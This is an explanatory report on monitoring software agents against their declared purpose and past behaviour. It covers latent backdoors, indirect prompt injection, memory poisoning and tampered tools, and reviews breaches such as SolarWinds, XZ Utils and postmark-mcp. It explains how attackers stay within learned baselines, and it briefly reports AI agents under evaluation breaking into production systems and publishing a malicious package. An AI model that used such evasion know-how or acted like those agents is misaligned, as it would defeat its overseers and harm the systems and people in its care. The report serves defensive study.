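# Behavioural intent verification and agents compromised after a legitimate history

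## What the check does and which compromised agents it faces

Behavioural intent verification is a security check in which a monitoring system compares a software agent's actions with the purpose its operator gave it and with its past behaviour. The system blocks an action or raises an alarm when the match is poor. The method borrows from older ways of monitoring users and computer networks for intruders, and security vendors now sell it for agents built on language models. It is weak against an agent that works as intended for months and then falls under an attacker's control, because at that moment nearly all the evidence available to the check dates from before the attack.

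*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or schedules a payment. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and authorises its work, and the verifier is the system that runs the check.

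Suppose a company uses an ordinary invoice agent that reads bills from a mailbox, matches them against purchase orders, enters them in the accounts and schedules payments to approved suppliers. Its history covers 10,000 actions over 50 days, at 200 a day. Of those actions, 100 (1%) were legitimate but unusual for this agent, such as an amount far above the norm, a first bill in a foreign currency or a supplier's new bank account. The point of compromise is action 10,001, the first of day 51, when an attacker begins to influence what the agent does.

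### What the verifier sees

An agent works in a loop, which He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, formalise. Before step $t$ the model receives a context

$$H_t = (T,\ A_{1:t-1},\ O_{1:t-1}),$$

where $T$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ are the agent's earlier actions and $O_{1:t-1}$ are the results that came back. From this context the model produces its next action: some optional text and a set of tool calls, each with a function name and arguments. The results join the context and the loop runs again.

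A verifier outside the model can record all of these items, along with messages to people and to other agents, but it cannot record what caused an action. Suppose the invoice agent schedules a payment to a known supplier at a new account number. The log entry is the same whether the supplier changed banks or an attacker wrote the email announcing the change. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes the general problem that the same action may continue the user's request or follow from something planted in outside content. He et al. single out attacks that need no extra tools and only alter the arguments of authorised calls. These are harder to stop because restricting the agent's tools does not block them.

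Asking the agent for its reasons doesn't solve this, because a compromised model can generate a plausible justification after the fact. Researchers have tried to infer the cause of an action from outside the agent, by measuring how much the action depends on the user's words and how much on content returned by tools. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) shows why that measurement misleads. In its audited sample of legitimate actions, user-side evidence dominated in 75.0% of cases where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 16.7% of cases where the agent had to fetch it with a tool. An invoice agent fetches almost every value it uses, so even its legitimate payments would appear to be driven by tool content.

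The cause can also come much earlier. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) includes a case in which an instruction in persistent memory led to a data disclosure after a chain of tool operations. The log may also be unreliable. *Right to History* (2026) reviews several agent frameworks and finds none that keeps a tamper-evident record outsiders could check.

### Two comparisons under one name

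"Intent verification" has no agreed definition. In *Agent Intent*, Ernstberger complains that the industry uses "intent" to mean several things, including the task an agent was configured to do, what the human meant, the model's stated reasoning, and whatever a sequence of actions appears to imply. He has a commercial interest in this dispute because he founded a company that sells identity infrastructure for agents, but the research literature supports his complaint.

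In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) extract an "Intent Profile" from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, in that order of precedence. An execution preserves intent if every action in it is consistent with the profile, and a single inconsistent action counts as "intent drift". The profile excludes the current user's request because the user may be mistaken or hostile. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) instead evaluates actions against what the user wants. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, defines drift as a mismatch between the manifest an agent submits and its actual objective.

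*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compares the declared and actual capabilities of skills, the add-on packages that extend an agent, by analysing their code and instructions. Of 49,943 skills in one public registry, 80.0% deviated from their declarations in some way, and the paper's classifier classed 81.1% of the deviations as developer oversight. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack when developers write declarations carelessly.

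Here behavioural intent verification means a check with two parts:

- fit with the declared purpose, which is the task, role and limits that the operator has authorised;
- fit with past conduct, which the verifier usually judges against a baseline, a statistical description of normal behaviour learned from the history.

Several designs already check an agent's activity against both its declared purpose and its past behaviour. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) lists both consistency with declared objectives and adherence to established patterns. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) attaches a behavioural baseline to each agent's identity and also compares the agent's activity with its declared purpose. The security vendor Lasso sells a product that does both, and its *Introducing Intent Security* (2026) gives an example of the purpose check working alone. A user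 asks for a code push and the agent exports a PDF, which is a mismatch whatever the agent did in the past.

The two parts can disagree. If the invoice agent has paid an employee's private account every month for a year, another such payment fits its past behaviour but violates its purpose. The reverse may be true of a burst of forty payments to approved suppliers at three in the morning. Both parts also need a reliable reference to check the agent against. Copty and colleagues assume that the policies and configuration behind their profile are authentic, but an attacker who edits those documents changes the reference as well as the agent.

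"Verification" is too strong a word for a check on intent. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a system can verify conformance with a rule but only estimate fit with an intent. It proposes that systems report the two separately, with a pass or fail for the rules and a score marked as uncertain for the intent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists "semantic intent verification" among five gaps that no current technology closes.

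### Three agents with the same clean record

Imagine three invoice agents, each with 10,000 acceptable actions on file.

This report concerns late takeovers, in which an agent was honest until someone else gained influence over it. The agent's record is true evidence that a particular combination of model, instructions and memory did acceptable work up to action 10,000. Because the baseline describes honest conduct, a change in behaviour can at least be compared with it.

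The impostor was malicious from its first day and behaved well to gain trust. Its record proves only that good conduct served its controller's purposes for 10,000 actions, and the baseline describes the attacker's cover. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) notes that a system that authorises on behavioural trust alone lets such an adversary keep its privileges for as long as it behaves well. It may keep them even after occasional attacks. In a test reported in *DynaTrust* (2026), a hostile agent worked among cooperating agents. Its trust score dropped when it attacked on turns 7 and 34, recovered somewhat during the benign turns that followed, and did not fall below the threshold for removal until turn 69. The clean replacement reached a score of about 0.95 within three turns, and an impostor could presumably gain trust as quickly.

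The agent with a dormant trigger carries a hidden rule that switches its behaviour when some condition holds. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes this as a conditional policy, here in simplified notation:

$$p(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

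where $a$ is the action, $s$ is everything the system can react to (input, retrieved documents, memory, scaffolding) and $T$ is now the trigger test. The trigger may be a rare phrase, but it may also be a date, a conjunction of ordinary business terms, a particular set of permissions or something that builds up over many turns. The clean record proves that the trigger has not fired. A sound agent would have produced the same 10,000 actions, so their number does nothing to separate the two.

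NIST has a separate category for models that pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has compromised them. These models can also cause harm, but there is no takeover to detect.

Late takeovers and dormant triggers can overlap. Matsuoka describes two-stage attacks in which one message plants a rule in an agent's memory and a later, innocent-looking message activates it. If an attacker plants the rule on day 51 and activates it thirty days later, the invoice agent adds 6,000 ordinary actions to its record in the meantime.

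### How an honest agent changes hands

An attacker has several ways in, most of them older than agents.

- Stolen credentials: the attacker uses the agent's keys or tokens, and outside services accept them as before.
- Injected instructions: text in an email, document or tool result redirects the model, a technique known as indirect prompt injection.
- Poisoned memory: a false note changes what the agent takes for routine. In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), an invented refund habit in the memory file of OpenClaw, a widely used agent, led it to issue unauthorised refunds in batches.
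- A changed tool: the tool behaves differently after the operator has admitted it. *ProbeID* (2026) tests tools against a reference taken at admission, yet changes that its probes did not reach still tainted 9 of 16 agent tasks.
- A changed model: someone substitutes the model file or supplies a poisoned modification of it.
- A changed configuration: someone rewrites the agent's standing instructions. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person posing as the owner in a new private channel persuaded an agent to modify all its persistent instruction files.

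In credential theft, unlike the other routes, the agent itself may stay intact while someone else acts in its name. Matsuoka classifies the other routes by where the compromise is located, which largely determines how long it lasts.

| Where it sits | How it gets there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, or an adapter (a small add-on to them) | Poisoned training data, fine-tuning, a substituted copy | Travels with the model file and may survive further training |
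| Stored memory and retrieved documents | A poisoned record, summary or saved example | As long as the store keeps the entry |
| Scaffolding and extensions | Startup prompt, identity file, tool description, plugin, approval rule | Often across restarts, depending on the design |
| Metadata that software interprets around the model | An altered chat template or tokenizer setting | Travels with the model package, even with the weights unchanged |
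| Passing input | An email, web page, tool result or peer message | Normally until the context ends, unless something copies it into memory or configuration |
| Executable files | An unsafe loader, dependency, installer or script | As long as ordinary malware |

Matsuoka calls an implant latent if it stays inactive under ordinary observation but changes how the agent will act in future, and durable if it survives clearing the current context. A hostile email is usually neither, but it becomes durable once the agent saves its content. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that catalogues software risks, reports memory poisoning that changed behaviour long after the first interaction. In Matsuoka's most extreme scenario, one trigger activates dormant rules across a whole fleet of agents and recovery fails. He found no publicly documented instance of this in the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026,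 although each component has worked in experiments.

### Why a good record stops counting

The argument against relying on history runs in four steps.

1. The history is evidence about whatever controlled the agent while the history accumulated.
2. A compromise breaks that link. After it, the old pattern continues only as far as the attacker needs it to or bothers to imitate it.
3. Identity and permissions stay valid. Current mechanisms, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, authenticate the container and not the content. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) likewise warns that an agent's established identity does not make a valid credential safe to use after a security incident upstream. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) works through a trading agent whose model, tools, credentials and configuration all stay the same while its instructions may have become corrupt.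 Attestation, signed evidence of what is running, would reveal a swapped model but not a hostile email.
4. Few actions exist yet under the new control. Ten actions into day 51, the attacker accounts for 10 entries out of 10,010. Had all ten been unusual, the share of unusual actions in the whole record would have risen from 1.0% to about 1.1%.

A little arithmetic shows what the record does contribute. Let $c$ be the probability that the agent is compromised by now, $h$ the chance that an honest agent's next action is harmful, and $m$ the same chance for an agent under attack. Then

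$$P(\text{harm}) = (1-c)\,h + c\,m.$$

The record of 10,000 actions with none harmful puts $h$ below roughly 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, if actions are independent. It limits $c$ much less tightly. Even if the operator knows that no takeover occurred in those 50 days, a takeover rate of nearly 6% a day is compatible with the record at the same confidence. The record contains no data on $m$. The invoice agent is compromised from action 10,001 onward, so $c$ equals 1 and only $m$ still matters.

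A competent verifier uses the history as a description of normal behaviour and looks for departures from it, rather than averaging over the whole record. The four steps do not rule out this use. But this works only if the attacker's actions look different from the agent's usual ones, and early on they often do not. Someone preparing to divert payments may first open purchase orders and look up suppliers, as the agent has done thousands of times. The invoice agent also produces about two unusual actions on any honest day, so one changed bank account on day 51 is an ordinary event by itself.

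## Past cases of trusted software that was taken over

Past breaches are the best guide to which takeovers a behavioural check should catch. Five have enough public detail to compare. Attackers put malicious code in an update of SolarWinds' network software in 2020, and a contributor planted a backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils in 2024. In August 2025 a thief used stolen access tokens belonging to the Drift chat agent, and in September an email tool called postmark-mcp began copying its users' messages. In early 2026 a breach at Context.ai, which makes AI agents for office work, gave attackers access to the hosting company Vercel.

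None of the first known alarms in the five cases came from comparing the trusted software's live actions with its earlier ones. The postmark-mcp case comes closest, because a security company caught the tool by comparing a new version with older ones.

### Stolen tokens: Drift and Context.ai

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies usually connect to their other systems to track dealings with customers, according to The Record. The connections use OAuth tokens, credentials that let one online service act inside another without a password. The attack on Drift began at Salesloft, which had bought it in 2024. From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows there, according to Salesloft's account quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The intruder then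 entered Drift's cloud environment and took Drift customers' tokens, according to a Salesloft statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*.

According to Google's dates, reported in the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's client alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, the thief copied data from customers' Salesforce accounts, which store sales records, between 8 and 18 August. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The first theft came about five months after the first intrusion, and Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft's GitHub in March* puts the delay in detection at six months.

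This was a late takeover through stolen credentials. Each customer's clean record began when that customer connected Drift. Salesloft's staff could have seen a new guest user and new workflows in the code repository, rare events of the kind a baseline can flag. A customer could have seen requests carrying Drift's valid token in its Salesforce log. The chatbot had no part in those requests, so a verifier that recorded only the chatbot's own actions would have had nothing new to compare with the past.

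CyberScoop reported that Google's security researchers gave the first public warning in August. It is unclear what sign prompted the warning, and in September Salesloft still had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account.

The Vercel breach happened in a similar way, through a smaller company. Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025, with a feature that let agents act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the attack to about February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. By then the product had been in service for about eight months.

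In March the attacker entered Context.ai's servers, took users' tokens and used one to open the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. From there they reached Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords and keys. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April.

Context.ai noticed and stopped the intrusion into its servers in March. It hired a forensic firm, warned one customer and shut the product down. But it missed the token theft that affected Vercel during that investigation, and learned of it only in April, from information Vercel supplied and a further look at its own systems.

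Trend Micro says detection was slow because such a token needs no password, still works after a password change and is rarely reviewed again once a user has approved it. Its requests fall within the permissions the application holds.

Vercel (2026) has not said in its public bulletin who first noticed the attack or how. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure, about a leaked key that he said had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single public report, not a forensic finding. If the report is right, the earliest known sign of the attack was a key found outside Vercel, and comparing the Context.ai agent's actions with its baseline would not have revealed it.

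Once Vercel's staff knew what to look for, they searched logs of network requests and environment variable reads, starting from known indicators of the attack, and found a small number of further compromised accounts. They also found a few accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to this attack. The logs contained these traces, but the published reports do not describe any monitor finding them in time.

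The attacker's speed might also have stood out against a baseline of normal behaviour, since fast enumeration of customer settings is unusual for an employee's account. Vercel judged the attacker highly sophisticated partly because of this speed, and its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, suspected that AI had accelerated the operation. Trend Micro warns, however, that alarm thresholds tuned on older attacks, carried out at human speed, may miss faster ones.

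### Records built as cover: XZ Utils and postmark-mcp

XZ Utils is a compression library that most Linux systems include. An account named Jia Tan began contributing to it in late 2021, did useful maintenance for more than two years and gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024 the account published a release with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported the backdoor five weeks later. He had noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than before and used too much processor time.

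Most observers think an impostor ran the account from the start. Nobody has publicly identified the person behind it, so it may have changed hands later. The backdoor also resembled a dormant trigger, since it ran only commands that carried the attacker's cryptographic signature.

Freund noticed a deviation from normal in a computer's speed, but nothing in the contributor's conduct warned him. The attacker's two years of good work as a contributor had helped get the backdoor published.

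The postmark-mcp package was a second impostor, with a much shorter record. It was an MCP server, a package that gives an AI assistant tools, in this case for sending email through the Postmark service. Postmark had nothing to do with it. According to Koi, which sells software for vetting such packages, 15 versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address.

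According to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), version 1.0.0 of the package appeared on 15 September 2025, and the malicious code followed within two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September and counts 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. This package had only about two days of legitimate history, but a system that measured trust by counting clean releases would have credited its publisher with 15.

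The code that Snyk published also shows how little an agent's own log would have revealed:

1. The agent called the tool with a recipient, a subject and a text, as it always had.
2. The tool added the hidden recipient after it had received the call.
3. The tool replied that it had sent the email and returned a message number.

The call and the reply had the same form as before. The server reported its version to the agent as 1.0.0, although the installed package was version 1.0.18. The change was visible only in the package's code or in the email logs. Snyk advised users to search those logs for the outside address.

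Koi's "risk engine" flagged the change in behaviour between versions, and Koi's researchers then read the code. This is the only one of the five cases in which an alarm is known to have come from comparing the trusted software with its own past behaviour. The only evidence for this is the account of Koi, the engine's vendor. Koi does not say when the engine flagged the change. It also does not report how many harmless updates the engine flags, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

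By 25 September, about eight days after it turned malicious, the package was no longer on npm, the registry that distributed it. A public database entry, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed the next day. Copies already installed kept forwarding emails until someone removed them. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.

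### Poisoned updates from honest suppliers

SolarWinds is the best-known case of attackers taking over an honest supplier. Companies had used its Orion software to monitor their networks for more than a decade. According to SolarWinds' timeline, attackers had entered its systems by September 2019, and updates carrying their malware began reaching customers in March 2020. The malware waited up to two weeks after installation before contacting its controllers, and it disguised the traffic as Orion's routine reporting.

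SolarWinds learned of the malware in December 2020 from the security firm FireEye, which was a customer and a victim. FireEye had begun to investigate because of an unusual event, the registration of a second phone to one of its employees' logins. This happened more than eight months after the first poisoned update, and Orion's own behaviour had not revealed the attack in that time.

Attackers still take over trusted software, and they now target the tools around AI agents. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026. The first compromised more than 170 software packages with over 518 million combined downloads, and the second put backdoors into 32 packages from Red Hat. The malware used AI coding assistants' configuration files to keep running.

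In October 2026, attackers used an unrevoked master key for LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models, to steal GitHub tokens. They then used the tokens to hijack a release pipeline and publish a malicious package, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

Two prominent agent incidents of 2026 involved no takeover. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic agent, also under evaluation, published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. No outside attacker was steering the agents in either incident, so a verifier would have had no point of compromise to find.

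These cases also don't include a dormant rule inside an AI agent, and Matsuoka found no public instance of such rules activating across a fleet. Operators who want to protect against them therefore have no timeline from a real incident to use in planning.

### How long intruders stay

The best-known statistics on detection come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which reports every year on the breaches it investigates. Its main measure is dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before being detected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations from 2025 and gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average.

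The invoice agent takes 200 actions a day, so an attacker who stayed for the median time would control 2,800 actions. An attacker who stayed 122 days would control 24,400, more than twice as many as the agent took before it was compromised.

| Dwell time in Mandiant's cases | Days | Actions by the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Median, all investigations | 14 | 2,800 |
| Median, espionage | 122 | 24,400 |
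| Average, BRICKSTORM | 393 | 78,600 |

Intruders can also stay longer than the logs of their entry are kept. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, and Mandiant warns that this leaves them unable to find out how an intruder got in a year earlier. Some intruders clear the logs.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the investigations. An outside party notified them in 34%, and the attacker did so in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases the attacker was the most common source, at 44%, because a ransom demand reveals the break-in. A second-hand summary on longform.social gives a median of nine days for intrusions that victims found themselves and 25 days for those that outsiders reported.

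These figures are a weak guide to AI agents. They cover only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so they leave out attackers nobody has noticed. Mandiant also attributes the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and systemic failures, and does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

The median also combines very different situations. North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities, had a median of 122 days too, but they are closer to impostors than to honest staff who have been compromised.

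Days are too coarse a unit for software. Mandiant found that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An agent with permission to make payments could do serious damage long before a 14-day period ended.

The 52% does not measure the success of behavioural monitoring either, because a victim may find an intrusion through a malware scanner, a routine audit or an employee's suspicion, and Mandiant's summary does not separate these. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) recommends alarms for deviations from established baselines, such as bulk data requests and suspicious use of integration tokens. The advice fits the Drift thefts well, but Kutscher is a vice-president of a company that sells security services, and the published figures do not test the advice.

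### What raised the alarm

| Case | Kind of compromise | Clean record | How long it went on | First known sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Honest supplier taken over | More than ten years | Over eight months after the first poisoned update | A second phone on an employee's login at a customer |
| XZ Utils | Impostor, probably | Over two years | Five weeks | Slow logins on a test machine |
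| Drift | Stolen credentials | Differs by customer | Five to six months, with 11 days of known thefts | Unclear; Google gave the public warning |
| postmark-mcp | Impostor | Two days, 15 versions | About eight days | Changed behaviour in a new version |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Stolen credentials | About eight months | About two months | Context.ai saw a server intrusion; Vercel's first sign is unknown |

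The length of the clean record had no visible relation to how soon anyone noticed the compromise. In each case, outsiders helped uncover it. FireEye told SolarWinds, Freund had no role in the XZ project, Koi had no connection with the publisher of postmark-mcp, and Context.ai needed Vercel's information to learn about the stolen tokens.

The extra phone, the slow logins and the new line of code all mattered as departures from what someone expected. But except in the postmark-mcp case, the deviation showed up in something other than the trusted party's own conduct, and a person happened to be curious enough to pursue it, which an operator cannot count on.

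Public cases probably understate how well monitoring works, because a company whose monitor stops a takeover on the first day has no breach to disclose and little reason to publish. The five cases show that several serious takeovers got past whatever checks were in place and that good evidence of success is scarce, but they don't show that behavioural checks usually fail.

The more useful lesson for the operator of the invoice agent is that it matters where the verifier records its data. If a thief copies the agent's payment token and uses it from another computer, as in the Drift case, the new payments appear in the bank's log but the agent's log stays normal. If a corrupted payment tool changes the account number after the agent has called it, much as postmark-mcp added a recipient, the agent's log shows a correct payment to an approved supplier. More history would not help in either case,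 because the harmful act never enters the record that the verifier checks.

A verifier that watches only the agent's own calls might catch takeovers that change what the agent decides to do, such as those that use hostile emails, false memories or rewritten instructions. None of the five cases is of this kind. The nearest example in Mandiant's investigations is QUIETVAULT, malware that looked for an AI command-line tool on the victim's machine and gave it prepared prompts. The tool then helped search for configuration files and locate GitHub tokens. Coding assistants routinely open configuration files, so a baseline built from the tool's past behaviour would have had to distinguish the malware's searches from the developer's.

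## Building a baseline from the agent's history and keeping it current

Whoever builds a baseline must decide which features of each action to record, how much history to use and when new behaviour may change the baseline. An attacker can exploit each of these decisions. A feature the baseline omits can change without raising an alarm, and a baseline that keeps updating will gradually absorb an undetected intruder's behaviour.

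### Profiles of users and programs

Dorothy Denning set out the general design in 1987, in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Her system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares new audit records with the matching profile, reports anomalies and updates the profile when necessary. It uses a separate set of rules to look for known kinds of misuse.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. A program opens files, reads them and starts other programs by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system. The method stores which calls follow which others at short distances. With a lookahead of three calls, it works as follows:

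1. Take a trace of normal behaviour, such as open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close.
2. Slide a window of four calls along the trace. For each call, store the calls that came one, two and three places later. In this trace, "read" and "getrlimit" both follow "open" at distance one.
3. Slide the same window along a new trace and count the pairs that are not in the store.

A trace of $L$ calls with a lookahead of $k$ contains

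$$k\left(L - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)$$

pairs, which is 18 for the trace above. If a new trace has "open" instead of "mmap" in fourth place, four of its 18 pairs are new, a mismatch rate of 22%.

The main test used sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers wrote 112 artificial messages to cover as many normal variations as possible, including different lengths, forwarded mail and bounced mail. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the store needed only about 1,500 entries. Almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The store covered roughly one in two million of the patterns that Unix calls could form, so nearly every possible pattern would have counted as unfamiliar.

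The researchers then compared other traces with the store. They also built a similar store for lpr, a printing program.

| Trace | Mismatches, window of six |
|---|---|
| Other ordinary programs, compared with sendmail | About 5% to 32% |
| Successful attack on sendmail through a command-line option | 4.1% |
| Successful attack on sendmail through an overlong log entry, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
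| Successful attack on sendmail through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Successful attack on lpr | 1.4% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two mailboxes forwarding to each other in a loop, with no attacker | 1.8% |

Every attack produced some mismatches, which was a strong result for such a simple method. But a higher mismatch rate did not mean a more dangerous event. The successful mail alias attack had a mismatch rate of 0.3%, while the rate for the accidental forwarding loop was six times as high. Any threshold low enough to catch that attack would also have raised an alarm for the loop. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold and had not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary work.

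A baseline built from a program's past system calls should work for many programs, because most program code is static and makes those calls at fixed places. The calls of an agent built on a language model aren't fixed in this way, because the model chooses each one from the current context and may do the steps of the same job in a different order next time. An agent with few tools and a narrow job can still be quite regular, so the method may work better for an invoice agent than for a general office assistant.

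### The same calls with a different bank account

Suppose the invoice agent handles a routine bill with three tool calls: read invoice, look up vendor, schedule payment. With a lookahead of two, the baseline stores three pairs. "Look up vendor" follows "read invoice" at distance one, "schedule payment" follows "read invoice" at distance two, and "schedule payment" follows "look up vendor" at distance one.

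On day 51 a hostile email persuades the agent to send a known supplier's payment to the attacker's account. The agent reads the invoice, looks up the vendor and schedules the payment. All three pairs are already in the store, so the mismatch rate is zero. A longer history would not help, because the baseline records only the names of the calls and the fraud is in an argument. Forrest and colleagues also left out arguments, along with timing, to see how well the simple version would work. They acknowledged that some intrusions might show up only in the features they ignored, and they expected to miss an intruder who used someone else's account.

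Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, put the general point formally. They wanted to find unapproved AI agents on office computers, which is a different problem from finding compromised ones, but the argument applies to both. They describe a running program $p$ by two sets of observations,

$$x(p) = (\beta(p),\ \iota(p)),$$

where $\beta$ is behaviour, such as the tree of processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and $\iota$ is identity, meaning the names of the software and of the remote services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if their $\beta$ is the same and their $\iota$ differs. A detector that uses only $\beta$ must give both twins the same verdict, so it either misses the agent or accuses the innocent program.

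To test this, the researchers ran 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads on one Windows laptop, five times. Three of the harmless workloads were twins, which ran the agents' scripts but connected to services such as a software package index instead of a language model. One behavioural rule flagged any interpreter (a program that runs scripts) that held an outbound encrypted connection and had started a command shell. A second rule applied the same test to any program. Both rules flagged every twin. The researchers' detector, which also looked up who was at the other end of the connection, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs.

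The test bench was small, and Canale and Soulis changed two of their detector's rules after seeing how it performed there. They note that finer behavioural features, such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives, might separate real agents from real scripts, so the result counts against simple structural rules but doesn't rule out richer behavioural ones. Whatever fixed set of features a baseline uses, though, the verifier can separate two actions only if it records something that differs between them. A baseline that records only call names can't distinguish an honest payment from a diverted one, because the call names are the same in both.

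The baseline could store every pairing of supplier and account number that the agent has paid, and flag any new pairing. This catches the diverted payment, but it also flags every supplier that really changes banks. If 20 of the 100 unusual actions in the agent's history were genuine bank changes, the rule raises a false alarm about once every two and a half days. An employee could phone the supplier each time.

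False alarms become more frequent as the baseline covers more arguments. If it tracks ten features, and each independently looks new in 1% of honest actions, then $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, of honest actions will have at least one new feature. At 200 actions a day, that makes about 19 false alarms. Exact matching doesn't work for free text, because a language model rarely words two emails the same way. The builder has to reduce such arguments to categories, like known and unknown recipients, and an attacker can then vary anything within a category.

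### Profiles that tie behaviour to a name

Recent systems record more context than a list of calls. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) builds profiles from provenance graphs, which record what each process read, wrote or started. The idea is that a process named nginx, a web server, should behave like other nginx processes. If it starts searching through files, its behaviour no longer matches its name.

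The system gives every item in the graph an identity: the name of a process, the name of a file or the port number of a network connection. A neural network then converts the item's operations, their timing and its neighbours in the graph into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{z}$. Training pulls items with the same identity together and pushes others apart. For each identity $c$, the system computes the centre $\mu_c$ of the benign examples and the smallest radius $R_c$ that encloses at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of them. It later flags an item that claims identity $c$ if

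$$\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mu_c \rVert > R_c$$

or if the centre nearest to $\mathbf{z}$ belongs to another identity. The best setting in their tests was $\epsilon = 0.02$, which leaves about 2% of the benign examples outside the boundary. If the invoice agent's future honest actions were spread in the same way, that would mean four false alarms a day.

ProvAgent performed best on THEIA, one of the recordings of activity on computers that a hired team attacked for the US defence research agency DARPA. THEIA contained 118 items connected with the attack and almost 700,000 harmless ones.

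| System | Attack items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProvAgent | 71 | 6,574 |
| MAGIC | 115 | 394,906 |
| Flash | 22 | 32,082 |
| Orthrus | 8 | 0 |

ProvAgent flagged less than 1% of the harmless items and found 60% of the attack items, but only about one in 93 flagged items was related to the attack. It did worse on the other six recordings, finding between 3.5% and 43% of the attack items. Many of the false alarms came from programs that look alike at this level, such as mv, which moves files, and sleep, which only waits.

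Yan and colleagues argue that a monitor needs a few good leads more than complete coverage, and they pass the alarms to a team of language models for investigation. In one THEIA attack, the first stage found four of 17 important clues, and the investigation using GPT-5.2 raised this to 16. When the researchers stopped the models from checking the baseline for how similar or identically named items normally behaved, the models treated ordinary irregularities as attacks, and the investigation kept expanding until it ran out of computing resources. This result is a reason for caution about replacing the baseline with a language model's judgement.

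A provenance profile might still miss the diverted payment. The same agent process would contact the same bank's server on the same port, so the graph would look the same as usual unless the designer made each payee account a separate item. Wagner and Soto (2002) and Goyal and colleagues (2023) showed that intruders can sometimes stay within a learned profile, although ProvAgent's results held steady in a test of one such attack on one recording.

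The method also learns its profiles from a short initial period that it assumes is benign. If an intruder is already present during that period, the method learns the intruder's behaviour as normal. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest generating clean examples in a controlled environment or reusing profiles from similar systems. The operator of the invoice agent could follow the first suggestion by running a fresh copy on old, verified bills. That baseline would be free of outside intruders, but it would miss any behaviour by live suppliers that the old bills don't show. A dormant trigger would also probably stay inactive during the run.

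### Why normal behaviour is hard to define

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, examined why machine learning is hard to use for detecting network intrusions. Their reasons include the diversity of network traffic, the serious consequences of errors and a "semantic gap", which means that a detector flags unusual activity but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. If the invoice agent's first payment to a new account raises an alarm, the baseline can't show whether the payment is part of an attack.

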